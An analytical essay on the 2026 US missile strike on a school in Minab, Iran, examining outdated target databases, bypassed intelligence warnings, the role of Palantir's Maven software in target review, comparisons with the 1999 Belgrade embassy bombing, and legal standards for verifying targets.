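That official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to the leaks that The Decoder summarises, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

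Lowell reported in the Guardian article *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a site is in the database, analysts may not review it again until someone considers striking it. This saves a great deal of work when the database lists thousands of sites in a country the United States may never fight. But it also means analysts must do most of the checking at once, just before a war, when they have the least time for it.

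The military also had too few people working on targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically and more closely.

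CNN's three sources said on July 7 that both MIDB and MARS marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. Senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, Cohen reports in a later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the warnings mentioned a school. The commanders apparently knew that much of their information was old, but not which entries were wrong as a result.

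### The opening attack

In the last days of February, US forces received the order for the opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. CNN's sources said senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly, just before the war and for weeks into it. Analysts could not update every entry, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. Lower-priority sites, including the Minab compound, kept their old entries.

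Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, but Minab had probably been on it much longer. In a letter of July 24, 2026, a U.S. senator described the school as having been on "preselected lists" of verified targets.

Minab was therefore a deliberate target, due a full target review. Former military leaders told the news site Semafor that people also recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). If something looks odd, the reviewers can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail.

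That last safeguard has a weakness because staff request the comparison when something already looks wrong, and a reviewer with only the old description and no older image to compare with the new one has little reason to suspect anything. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab, or whether Central Command, the regional headquarters, asked for the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

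Tomahawk cruise missiles, which normally fly to coordinates loaded before launch, struck before midday on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Erfan, following Bloomberg, reports that two hit the school and its grounds, and that the few children who survived inside the building were in its prayer room. Reuters found that the attack also hit at least six buildings in the Guards' compound. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested on March 4, based on the pattern of damage, that the school had been hit as part of a precision attack on the compound, perhaps because of outdated information. If so, the weapons worked as intended and the mistake was in the choice of aim point.

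President Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell traced this claim to an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost immediately. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported leaked preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. A Washington Post report the same day, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

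Officials have said much less on the record. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) recounts that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on May 19 that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July Trump acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. The military had still not officially accepted responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

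### How many people died

Full counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, gave the lowest, which includes 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of outside investigators that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, counted 157 dead in a report dated September 14. They included 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

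Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In a letter dated July 13, 2026, a group of U.S. senators cited reported figures of about 120 children and at least 175 people in total.

Foreign reporters could do little to check these figures. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported in March that the agency had been unable to reach the site because Iran must approve such visits. The UN mission's figure is probably the best available, because its investigators work for neither government and it nearly matches the local prosecutor's. State media's figure for children alone exceeds the mission's total.

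### Human error or reliance on AI

Many people suspected AI in the first days after the strike. Officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable, Gizmodo reported. On March 18, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the thousands of human analysts who compile target lists over many years.

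They argue that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site that the United States had listed long before. Analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or never entered it in the database. Albergotti concludes that AI probably would not have made this error, because software can take in far more information than people can.

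Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's own review. In Erfan's summary, they named flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The cuts affected the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Maven had reduced the time needed to build and check lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

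Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that looks for such problems.

Some coverage went beyond these findings. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, and the title of a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's software. The text of both articles describes AI as one of several contributing causes.

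Albergotti's sources mainly explain how a school came to be on the target list, while Bloomberg's also explain why nobody took it off. Both accounts can be true. The wrong description was in the database before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, so Maven did not create it. But staff may have relied on Maven in a way that meant they failed to catch the error.

The accounts disagree about whether AI was a cause at all. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they were closer to the evidence and spoke after investigators had interviewed the people involved. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the analyst's note and the bypassed warnings became public. Both groups of sources have an interest in the answer, however. Officials who approved a bad target might want to put some of the blame on AI, while those whose plans depend on Maven might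 prefer to blame an old database.

Software that compared recent images with old ones might well have spotted the fence, and an automatic check against public maps might have found the school. Albergotti's point about what AI could have caught is a good reason to build such checks, but it does not show that staff used AI properly in February, when Maven was running and the school stayed on the list.

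According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later found that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. "Recommended" could mean that the software identified the building as a target from sensor data, or that it ranked a site already on the list and proposed a weapon for it. The second seems more likely for a fixed target with an old entry, and it would mean that Maven passed on an existing mistake. Maven's involvement alone doesn't prove much, because the software supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to a Reuters figure cited in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

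### Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. The crew had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House committee that July.

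The CIA had proposed the target and knew its street address but not its coordinates. An officer estimated the position from the building numbers on nearby streets, a technique far too rough for aiming bombs, and ended up with the embassy's location. Staff then checked the coordinates against the no-strike databases. The embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases had its new location, so the check found no conflict. Later reviewers caught neither error.

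One intelligence officer suspected it was the wrong building and telephoned colleagues, but the doubt never reached anyone senior who could have removed the target. Some US officials knew where the new embassy was, but nobody reviewing the strike consulted them.

China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. The United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. Officials also promised to keep the databases of protected sites more current.

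In Belgrade the staff had a real military target but got its position wrong, while those who planned the Minab strike seem to have had the right position for a building but the wrong description of it. In both cases, a civilian building had stood there for years, the database did not show it, and someone who had noticed a problem could not get that information to the people deciding.

The number of targets differs too. The arms agency was the only target that the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, and a chain of human reviewers still approved it. So people might still have missed the error at Minab even if they had worked more slowly or without software.

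### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Belgrade | Minab | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Databases lacked the embassy's new location | Database still described the school as part of a base | None |
| A doubt that went nowhere | An officer telephoned colleagues | An analyst's note sat in an unlinked tool | None |
| Too many targets to check | No sign of this | More than 1,000 struck in a day | May have made it worse |
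| Warnings bypassed | None known | Commanders went ahead for "expediency" | Possibly indirect |
| Trust in a check that did not happen | Reviewers relied on incomplete databases | Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Depends on what staff believed Maven did |

The outdated record, the lost doubt, the staff shortage and the unlinked databases all predate AI. An unnamed US official told CNN in July that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If the United States had attacked Minab in 2018 without AI, its planners would have read the same wrong description.

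AI may have made the volume of targets harder to manage. Maven let a small staff prepare far more strikes than before without a similar increase in the number of old entries they could verify. Analysts dealt with the most dangerous targets first and never reached the compound at Minab. If the command had been able to attack only 100 sites on the first day, it might have left this one for later, and somebody might have looked at a current image of it.

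That argument depends on commanders ordering fewer strikes when they have slower tools. If they had ordered the same 1,000 strikes without Maven, their staff would have had even less time for each. The bypassed warnings are similarly hard to attribute to AI, because people chose to ignore them, and hurried commanders ignored warnings long before AI. But when a warning covers much of the target list, clearing it takes far more work for 1,000 targets than for 50, so the temptation to proceed without clearing it grows with the size of the attack that software makes possible.

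Expecting Maven to flag stale intelligence is a different sort of failure, because it can do harm even if the software works as designed. Palantir considered such checks outside its responsibility, while some staff apparently thought the software was doing them. If both reports are accurate, each side could reasonably have believed that the other was handling the checks. Reviewers who know that nobody has checked an entry may be uneasy about signing, but if they believe a system has checked it, they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the entry is current.

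Belgrade shows that this can happen without AI, since reviewers there were also reassured by a database that couldn't have revealed the error. But the scope of a protected-site list is obvious, because everyone knows it can only match what somebody has entered. Maven does so many jobs that it is much harder for a user to tell which problems it can detect. The staff's mistaken belief about Maven also needs a different remedy from bad data. Correcting the entry for Minab would have saved the school, but the staff would still have held that belief when the next outdated entry came up.

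### What the inquiry could settle

A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and submitted findings in April, according to members of Congress. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. The answers to several questions about the strike's causes depend on those findings or the records behind them.

One unanswered question is what Maven displayed. If the warnings from MIDB and MARS appeared beside the Minab entry, people overrode them. If Maven imported the entry without its warning, the software removed information that a reviewer needed, and Palantir's defence would look weaker. CNN's sources say that senior commanders knew of the warnings in general, but they do not say what an officer looking at this target would have seen.

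The age of the images is also uncertain. CNN's sources said the intelligence was a decade old, while The New York Times, according to The Decoder, reported that the images were seven years old. Seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above. In that case, analysts had an adequate image and did not recognise what it showed, which is a different failure from lacking one.

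Anyone who estimated civilian harm at Minab using images no more than 90 days old, as the limit requires, should have had a recent view of the schoolyard. If nobody made an estimate, the inquiry should explain why.

Claude's role is also disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that large language models scan and summarise documents there and are far from ready to make targeting decisions. A summary can still affect a targeting decision, for instance if it leaves out the date of the intelligence, but no public evidence shows that this happened at Minab.

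David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said on October 23 that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very probably right, because US procedure requires a commander to approve a deliberate target. It is not known what information that commander saw about the site, or how long anyone spent looking at it.

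## Target review when time runs short

The transfer claim assumes that the people reviewing a target have time to check it. Nobody outside the military knows how much time they had at Minab. Review times for other strikes are rarely public either, though Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person listed by one system. But the United States has published how many targets it struck in Iran, and officials have described Maven in enough detail to show where it saves time. This is enough to estimate how much checking the staff could have done.

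### Which steps get faster

While the US military was planning its attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS reports that an unnamed official at the agency that supplies US satellite intelligence said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster, and large language models had made it five times faster again.

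The human checks have not sped up nearly as much. To verify a target independently, an analyst needs evidence from outside the record under review, such as a recent image or an account from somebody who knows the street. If no recent image exists, a satellite or drone has to take one. A lawyer has to separate what the staff know about the particular building from what they assume.

Correcting a record takes even longer. Each site in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, so an analyst who spots a new fence still has to get the responsible agency to change the entry. Someone, usually a three-star commander, must then approve the target,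 a former senior defence official told the Washington Post. Reviewing 1,000 targets for one minute each would take a commander almost 17 hours.

When one stage of a process speeds up and the next does not, work piles up in front of the slower stage. Suppose a staff used to propose 100 targets a day and could check all of them properly. With software, it proposes 1,000 but can still properly check only 100. The commander can limit strikes to the 100 checked targets, find more reviewers, or let the reviewers spend less time on each target.

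The same pressure can build within minutes during a raid. In 2019, US special forces were attacking the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor said the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes Maven's part in the attack and notes that the US military rejected the survivor's claim. After the software found the vehicle, somebody still had to work out who was inside, and a raid leaves little time for that.

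In February 2026, Maven seems to have been much more useful for producing targets than for checking them. Since Minab, the military has used it for more of the checking.

### How many minutes a target gets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a count Defense One (2026) took from military fact sheets and statements. Central Command (CENTCOM) had counted close to 2,000 after about 100 hours, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) puts it at more than 11,000. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

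| Time since the war began | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| About 100 hours | Close to 2,000 | About 480 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 380 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The opening day was exceptional. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) mentions reports of a much higher figure, about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. Central Command's count is more believable for American strikes, because 5,000 in four days would leave only about 1,000 for the following nine.

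Israel's target production rose more steeply than the number of targets US forces could strike in a day, which increased tenfold. Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of Israel's armed forces said one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. There is less evidence on review times. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, writes that the pace in Iran left staff with drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, but gives no figure in minutes.

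Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on the day of the attack. Their combined 240 hours would allow 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or 7.2 minutes per check if every target needs two separate checks. With only 100 targets, they would have 144 minutes for each, enough to compare images and call someone about anything odd.

The figure of 20 reviewers is a guess based on the size of the Army cell in the Maven exercises, and the real staff may have been several times larger. A more serious objection is that the staff could have reviewed many of the targets before the first day. If the same 20 people had worked through the list over the previous 30 days, they would have had more than seven hours for each target. A high first-day total therefore does not prove that anyone rushed, because the time available for each target also depends on when the staff began reviewing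 and how many of the targets were on the list by then.

### How missed errors add up

The number of wrong targets that pass review is the number of targets, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Targets | Share that are wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
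| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99% | 0.2 |

Suppose 2 percent of proposed targets are errors and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. In a list of 100 targets, they would miss an average of 0.2 errors. In a list of 1,000, they would miss two if they were just as careful, but ten, or 50 times the original number, if the hurry meant they caught only half. Software that halved the error rate would reduce the ten to five, which is still more than the two that slower review would miss without it. To keep missed errors at 0.2 across 1,000 targets with the original error rate, reviewers would have to catch 99 percent of errors.

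A force that hit the same 1,000 sites over ten days, with equally good checks, would miss the same two errors. Albergotti, whose sources blamed people for Minab, still acknowledges that automation makes more strikes possible and could, in the worst case, produce deadly errors on a large scale.

Nobody has published the real error rates for finished target lists. In US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since. The tests measured tasks like telling a truck from a tree, so they do not show how many entries on a finished list are wrong.

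The calculation also wrongly assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch any error. Everyone who relies on the same faulty database will probably miss the same error, however much time they have, as happened in Belgrade. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), citing The New York Times, explains that US officers are supposed to consult the satellite agency's imagery when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date. That check can catch an outdated entry because it uses a second source, but it takes time, so it is an obvious step to skip when 1,000 targets are waiting.

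### Whether a chosen tempo excuses thinner checks

Whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the time available, which is awkward when the attacker decides that time. A staff that has planned 1,000 strikes for one day could truthfully say that it was not feasible to look at each one closely that day.

Whether a lack of time excuses a limited review should depend on the consequences of delay for the particular target. If a mobile launcher is about to fire, a quick check may be all that anyone can do, but a walled compound that has stood for decades will still be there next week, which leaves time for a fuller check. Just Security accepts that feasibility varies with time and resources, but finds it difficult to excuse a strike on a fixed site based on data that is years old when unclassified satellite images showed the change. It considers the failure to verify a separate violation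 from hitting a civilian building.

Völkerrechtsblog relays a related argument from the legal scholar Milanovic that the military could probably have identified the school, since journalists did so from open sources. This is convincing for one building. But the journalists knew which building to look at and that something had gone wrong there, while the military had thousands of sites to check and no such clue. The journalists' success shows that checking one site was easy, but not how much work it would take to check the whole list.

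A commander could reply that hitting many sites at once has military value because it gives the enemy less chance to move weapons out of the remaining sites, and aircrews may be safer before the air defences recover. This reply deserves weight, since the legal definition of feasibility takes military considerations into account. But the need to strike early does not explain why nobody verified the target in the months before. A command that runs out of time can also take a low-priority building off the first day's list.

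Commanders may also have a duty to organise enough checking. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, prepared for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which found that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. If so, a command could not use a shortage it had created as an excuse. But the report is not a court judgment, and the law does not fix how many analysts are enough.

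Woodcock and Dorsey worry about a more gradual change, in which hurried review comes to count as reasonable. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done in the circumstances. If fast campaigns become normal, most commanders will spend only a few minutes on a target, and an officer who did the same will look reasonable. The legal duty would stay the same, but fewer hurried decisions would breach it. They regard friction in the targeting process as useful because it gives people a chance to verify and doubt. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) also includes speed among the factors that can distort oversight and accountability.

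The standard could become stricter instead, because feasibility depends on the available technology as well as on time. If a command has software that can compare 1,000 sites with recent images overnight and doesn't run it, it has a weaker excuse than a staff in 1999 that would have had to compare them by eye. But armed forces mostly apply the standard to themselves, since few targeting decisions reach a court, and a force that chose a fast tempo has an interest in finding it reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey's fear is therefore the more realistic possibility, at least until outsiders can see how the reviews were done.

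### Where the time could come from

Much of the checking can happen years before a war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, interviewed in a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey describe, said internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The workload need not be heavy. If Iran had, say, 10,000 such targets, a five-year cycle would mean revalidating 2,000 a year, or about eight every working day.

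But the same analyst said the agency updated its targets far more slowly than the rules required, and that its leaders considered this acceptable. He also said analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, time was short in February largely because the agency had left work undone in earlier years, when there was no emergency.

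Advance checking helps less as a war goes on, because more of the targets are newly found and analysts have not had years to study them. The Washington Post reported in March that the United States was surging analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed, which suggests that the command had recognised it was short of analysts.

Defenders of the software can also point out that the urgency comes from orders, since nothing in Maven required the United States to strike 1,000 targets in a day. A commentary in Defense One (2026) argues that targets were found faster than they could be verified, but it also says the effort to generate targets faster than the enemy can respond dates back to at least the Vietnam War. Still, commanders order what they think their staff can deliver, and speed is a large part of what the software's makers sell. Al-Monitor reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's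 chief executive, has said a system that cuts the time between finding and hitting a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

A person sets the tempo, which helps with accountability. Somebody decided how many targets to attack on the first day, and investigators can ask whether that person knew how many the staff had verified and whether anyone proposed a smaller number. If they only asked the last reviewer why the review of a folder was so short, they would miss the more important decision.

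In the most hopeful case, staff use the time they save on clerical work for verification. By Drew Cukor's estimate, analysts before Maven used 97 percent of their time to gather data, which left about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift for analysis. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, an analyst would have six hours for analysis, enough to handle ten times as many targets and still give each one about two-thirds more analysis time than before.

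This benefit can disappear if the command also cuts the staff. Two thousand people who spend 3 percent of their time on analysis do as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 cannot match that, even if software does all the gathering. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was not describing the 2003 Iraq cell and many of its members were probably not analysts. But it shows that a small team can match a large one's output while doing less checking. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, reasoning that it makes the software's labels quick and easy to review, but CSIS cites no measured error rate.

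Two teams that specialise in protecting civilians have lost most of their staff. Bloomberg found, according to Erfan's summary, that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that a watchdog had found the Pentagon might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires.

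A 2022 programme called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, quotes officials who thought the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Others who had worked on civilian protection were more cautious, telling ProPublica that nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented casualties in Yemen and Iran. Maven did not cause the cuts, which were a policy choice by political leaders. But they reduced the Pentagon's capacity for this part of target review just as software was increasing the number of targets.

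### What records would show

The Pentagon probably holds much of the information needed to tell whether faster targeting reduced verification. For each target in Iran, it could release the dates of the latest image and the last revalidation, the hours reviewers worked, and whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. It could also release the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected before and after Maven came into use.

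A fall in rejections could mean either that the software had begun proposing better targets or that reviewers had stopped looking closely. To tell which, somebody outside the command would have to recheck a random sample of approved targets, without a deadline, and count the mistakes. If mistakes were rarer than before Maven and reviewers spent at least as long on each target, the time saved probably went into verification. If reviewers spent less time and more mistakes got through, the checks had become worse. Comparing similar kinds of target from the opening day and the slower weeks after it would help to separate the effect of the orders from that of the software.

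In 2026 a group of lawmakers asked the Pentagon for its civilian harm staffing and funding figures by July 9, according to ProPublica. The figures would help show how many people were available, but not how long they spent on each target. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths does not prove that Maven made targeting less accurate, because deaths can rise when a force carries out more strikes with the same accuracy.

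## Approving a recommendation whose basis cannot be inspected

More time for review helps only if the approving officer has something to examine. The officer can look for the weakest reason in an analyst's written recommendation, but an hour of review may be no more useful than a minute if the target folder contains only a label and a score from software.

Engineers call a system a black box if its users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. People use the term for several problems, some much easier to fix than others.

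### What the approver cannot see

The software that picks out possible targets in pictures is usually a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers during training until its answers match the examples. An engineer can print out every number and still find no recognizable reason for an answer. Developers can sometimes use a simpler model whose steps a person can follow, or add a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the tool highlights a fence, it shows that the fence mattered but not why the fence suggested a barracks. No method fully explains how a large network works internally.

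Experts disagree about how much explainability matters. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want developers to build it in from the start, and consider models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decisions. The campaign group Article 36 argues for a legal requirement of "explicability", which would rule out some systems altogether. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair a system, while the people who use it in the field need to predict when it will fail. Wood compares opaque systems to animals in combat roles, and worries that an explanation may make users think a system needs less checking than it does.

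Comparing the software to a bomb-detection dog works best where users quickly find out about mistakes. A handler cannot explain how a dog smells explosives but soon learns when the dog is unreliable, because somebody digs and either finds a bomb or doesn't. An officer who approves strikes on buildings may never learn what was inside them, and so has little chance to learn when the software is unreliable.

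The approver cannot see the training data either. A classifier that learned mostly from pictures of isolated desert bases may do badly in a town where schools stand next to barracks. Developers can document where the pictures came from, who labelled them and which kinds of building were rare, and a command can test the software on local images before relying on it. But Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble a data set that captures every aspect of a setting as changeable as a war, and documentation can reveal only the gaps that developers know about.

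The age and source of the intelligence behind an output are much easier to show. Software can carry the date and origin of each fact through to the final screen. By 2016 a fence divided the Minab school from the base, so a description of the building written in 2012 deserves far less weight than one written in 2017. An approver who sees only a score cannot tell which description it was based on. But software cannot display a date that nobody recorded, and intelligence agencies sometimes hide the origin of a report to protect an informant. Officers can also ignore the date, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike when they bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

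The screen also leaves out information. A yellow box around a building, of the kind Maven draws, does not by itself show the second most likely label, the evidence against the first, or the checks the software never ran. Unlisted checks may have mattered at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Designers could list the checks beside each recommendation, including any not done, along with the strongest contrary evidence. No approver could read everything, so approvers will always depend on someone else's choice of what to omit.

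Much of the argument about black boxes concerns the model's inner workings, which are the hardest part to make visible. A command could fix missing dates and unlisted checks with ordinary software, and these problems are closer to what reportedly went wrong at Minab.

### What 90 percent accuracy means

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of military buildings and 90 percent of civilian ones, and a command runs it over a city where 1 building in 20 is military. Out of 1,000 buildings, 50 are military, and the classifier correctly flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 civilian buildings as military. About two thirds of the 140 flagged buildings are therefore civilian.

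The result depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of all the buildings that are military.

| Situation | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 building in 20 is military | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| Half the buildings are military | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 in 20, plus a second check that makes independent mistakes | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19% |
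| 1 in 20, plus a second check that repeats the first one's mistakes | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1 in 20, with 99.5% accuracy on civilian buildings | 45 | About 5 | About 10% |

In a compound where half the buildings are military, the classifier is wrong about only one flag in ten. An approver who knows that it is "90 percent accurate", but not where the staff has been using it, cannot tell whether that error rate applies.

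A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. An analyst who is also right 90 percent of the time, but works from different evidence, would cut the share of flags that are wrong from 68 to 19 percent. If the analyst relies on the same out-of-date map label that caused the software's errors, the analyst may approve all 95 civilian buildings that the software wrongly flagged.

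The score on the screen may also not measure accuracy. Testers call a score calibrated if about 90 percent of the buildings that score 90 percent really are military. A score calibrated on test pictures in which half the buildings were military will be far too high in a city where only 1 in 20 is. The lawyer Marta Bo objects more broadly that an accuracy rate comes from a particular sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which are common in war.

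People neglect base rates even when no software is involved. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) retells a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation about a commander hunting three enemy officials. Credible intelligence puts three men in a white Jeep with a black roof. The commander has such a Jeep destroyed, but it is carrying civilians, because most cars in the area look like that. Heller finds the same mistake in the Kunduz hospital attack, where the military took the building's arches as a sign that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region.

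Software can repeat this mistake more often than a person can. An analyst might apply a bad rule of thumb to a few dozen buildings, while a classifier can apply one to every building in a city. The base rate is also likely to be lowest in such broad searches, where software saves the most labour.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same circumstances with the information available at the time. An early version of the rule comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, reasoning that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given how things appeared to him.

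The standard protects commanders from hindsight, but it also holds them to what a reasonably well-informed person would conclude from reasonable use of the available information. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used this test for proportionality in the 2003 trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes the reasonable commander as a relatively subjective standard that leaves a significant margin for judgement.

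What counts as reasonable use of information is unsettled when the information is a score. Blanchard and Bruun treat as an open question how far people may rely on AI systems to meet their legal duties. On a lenient view, a commander could rely on any system that the armed force has tested and issued, just as a ship's captain relies on radar. That view makes sense for locating an aircraft, but whether a system is probably right to flag a building as military depends on facts that the score may not reflect, such as how many nearby buildings are military and how old the image is.

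A reasonable commander should therefore know at least how often the software is wrong about similar sites, how old the evidence is, and whether anything independent supports the flag. None of this requires understanding a neural network. If the testers measured the error rate and their report is on the headquarters' server, it is hard to argue that the information was unavailable. If nobody has measured it, the commander has good reason to treat the flag as a lead for analysts to follow up. Assaad and Dorsey likewise hold that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use.

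The legal presumption that a normally civilian place is still civilian in case of doubt supports the same conclusion. The law does not express doubt as a percentage. But in the city where 1 building in 20 is military, a flagged building is still about twice as likely to be civilian as military, so the flag alone could hardly overcome the presumption.

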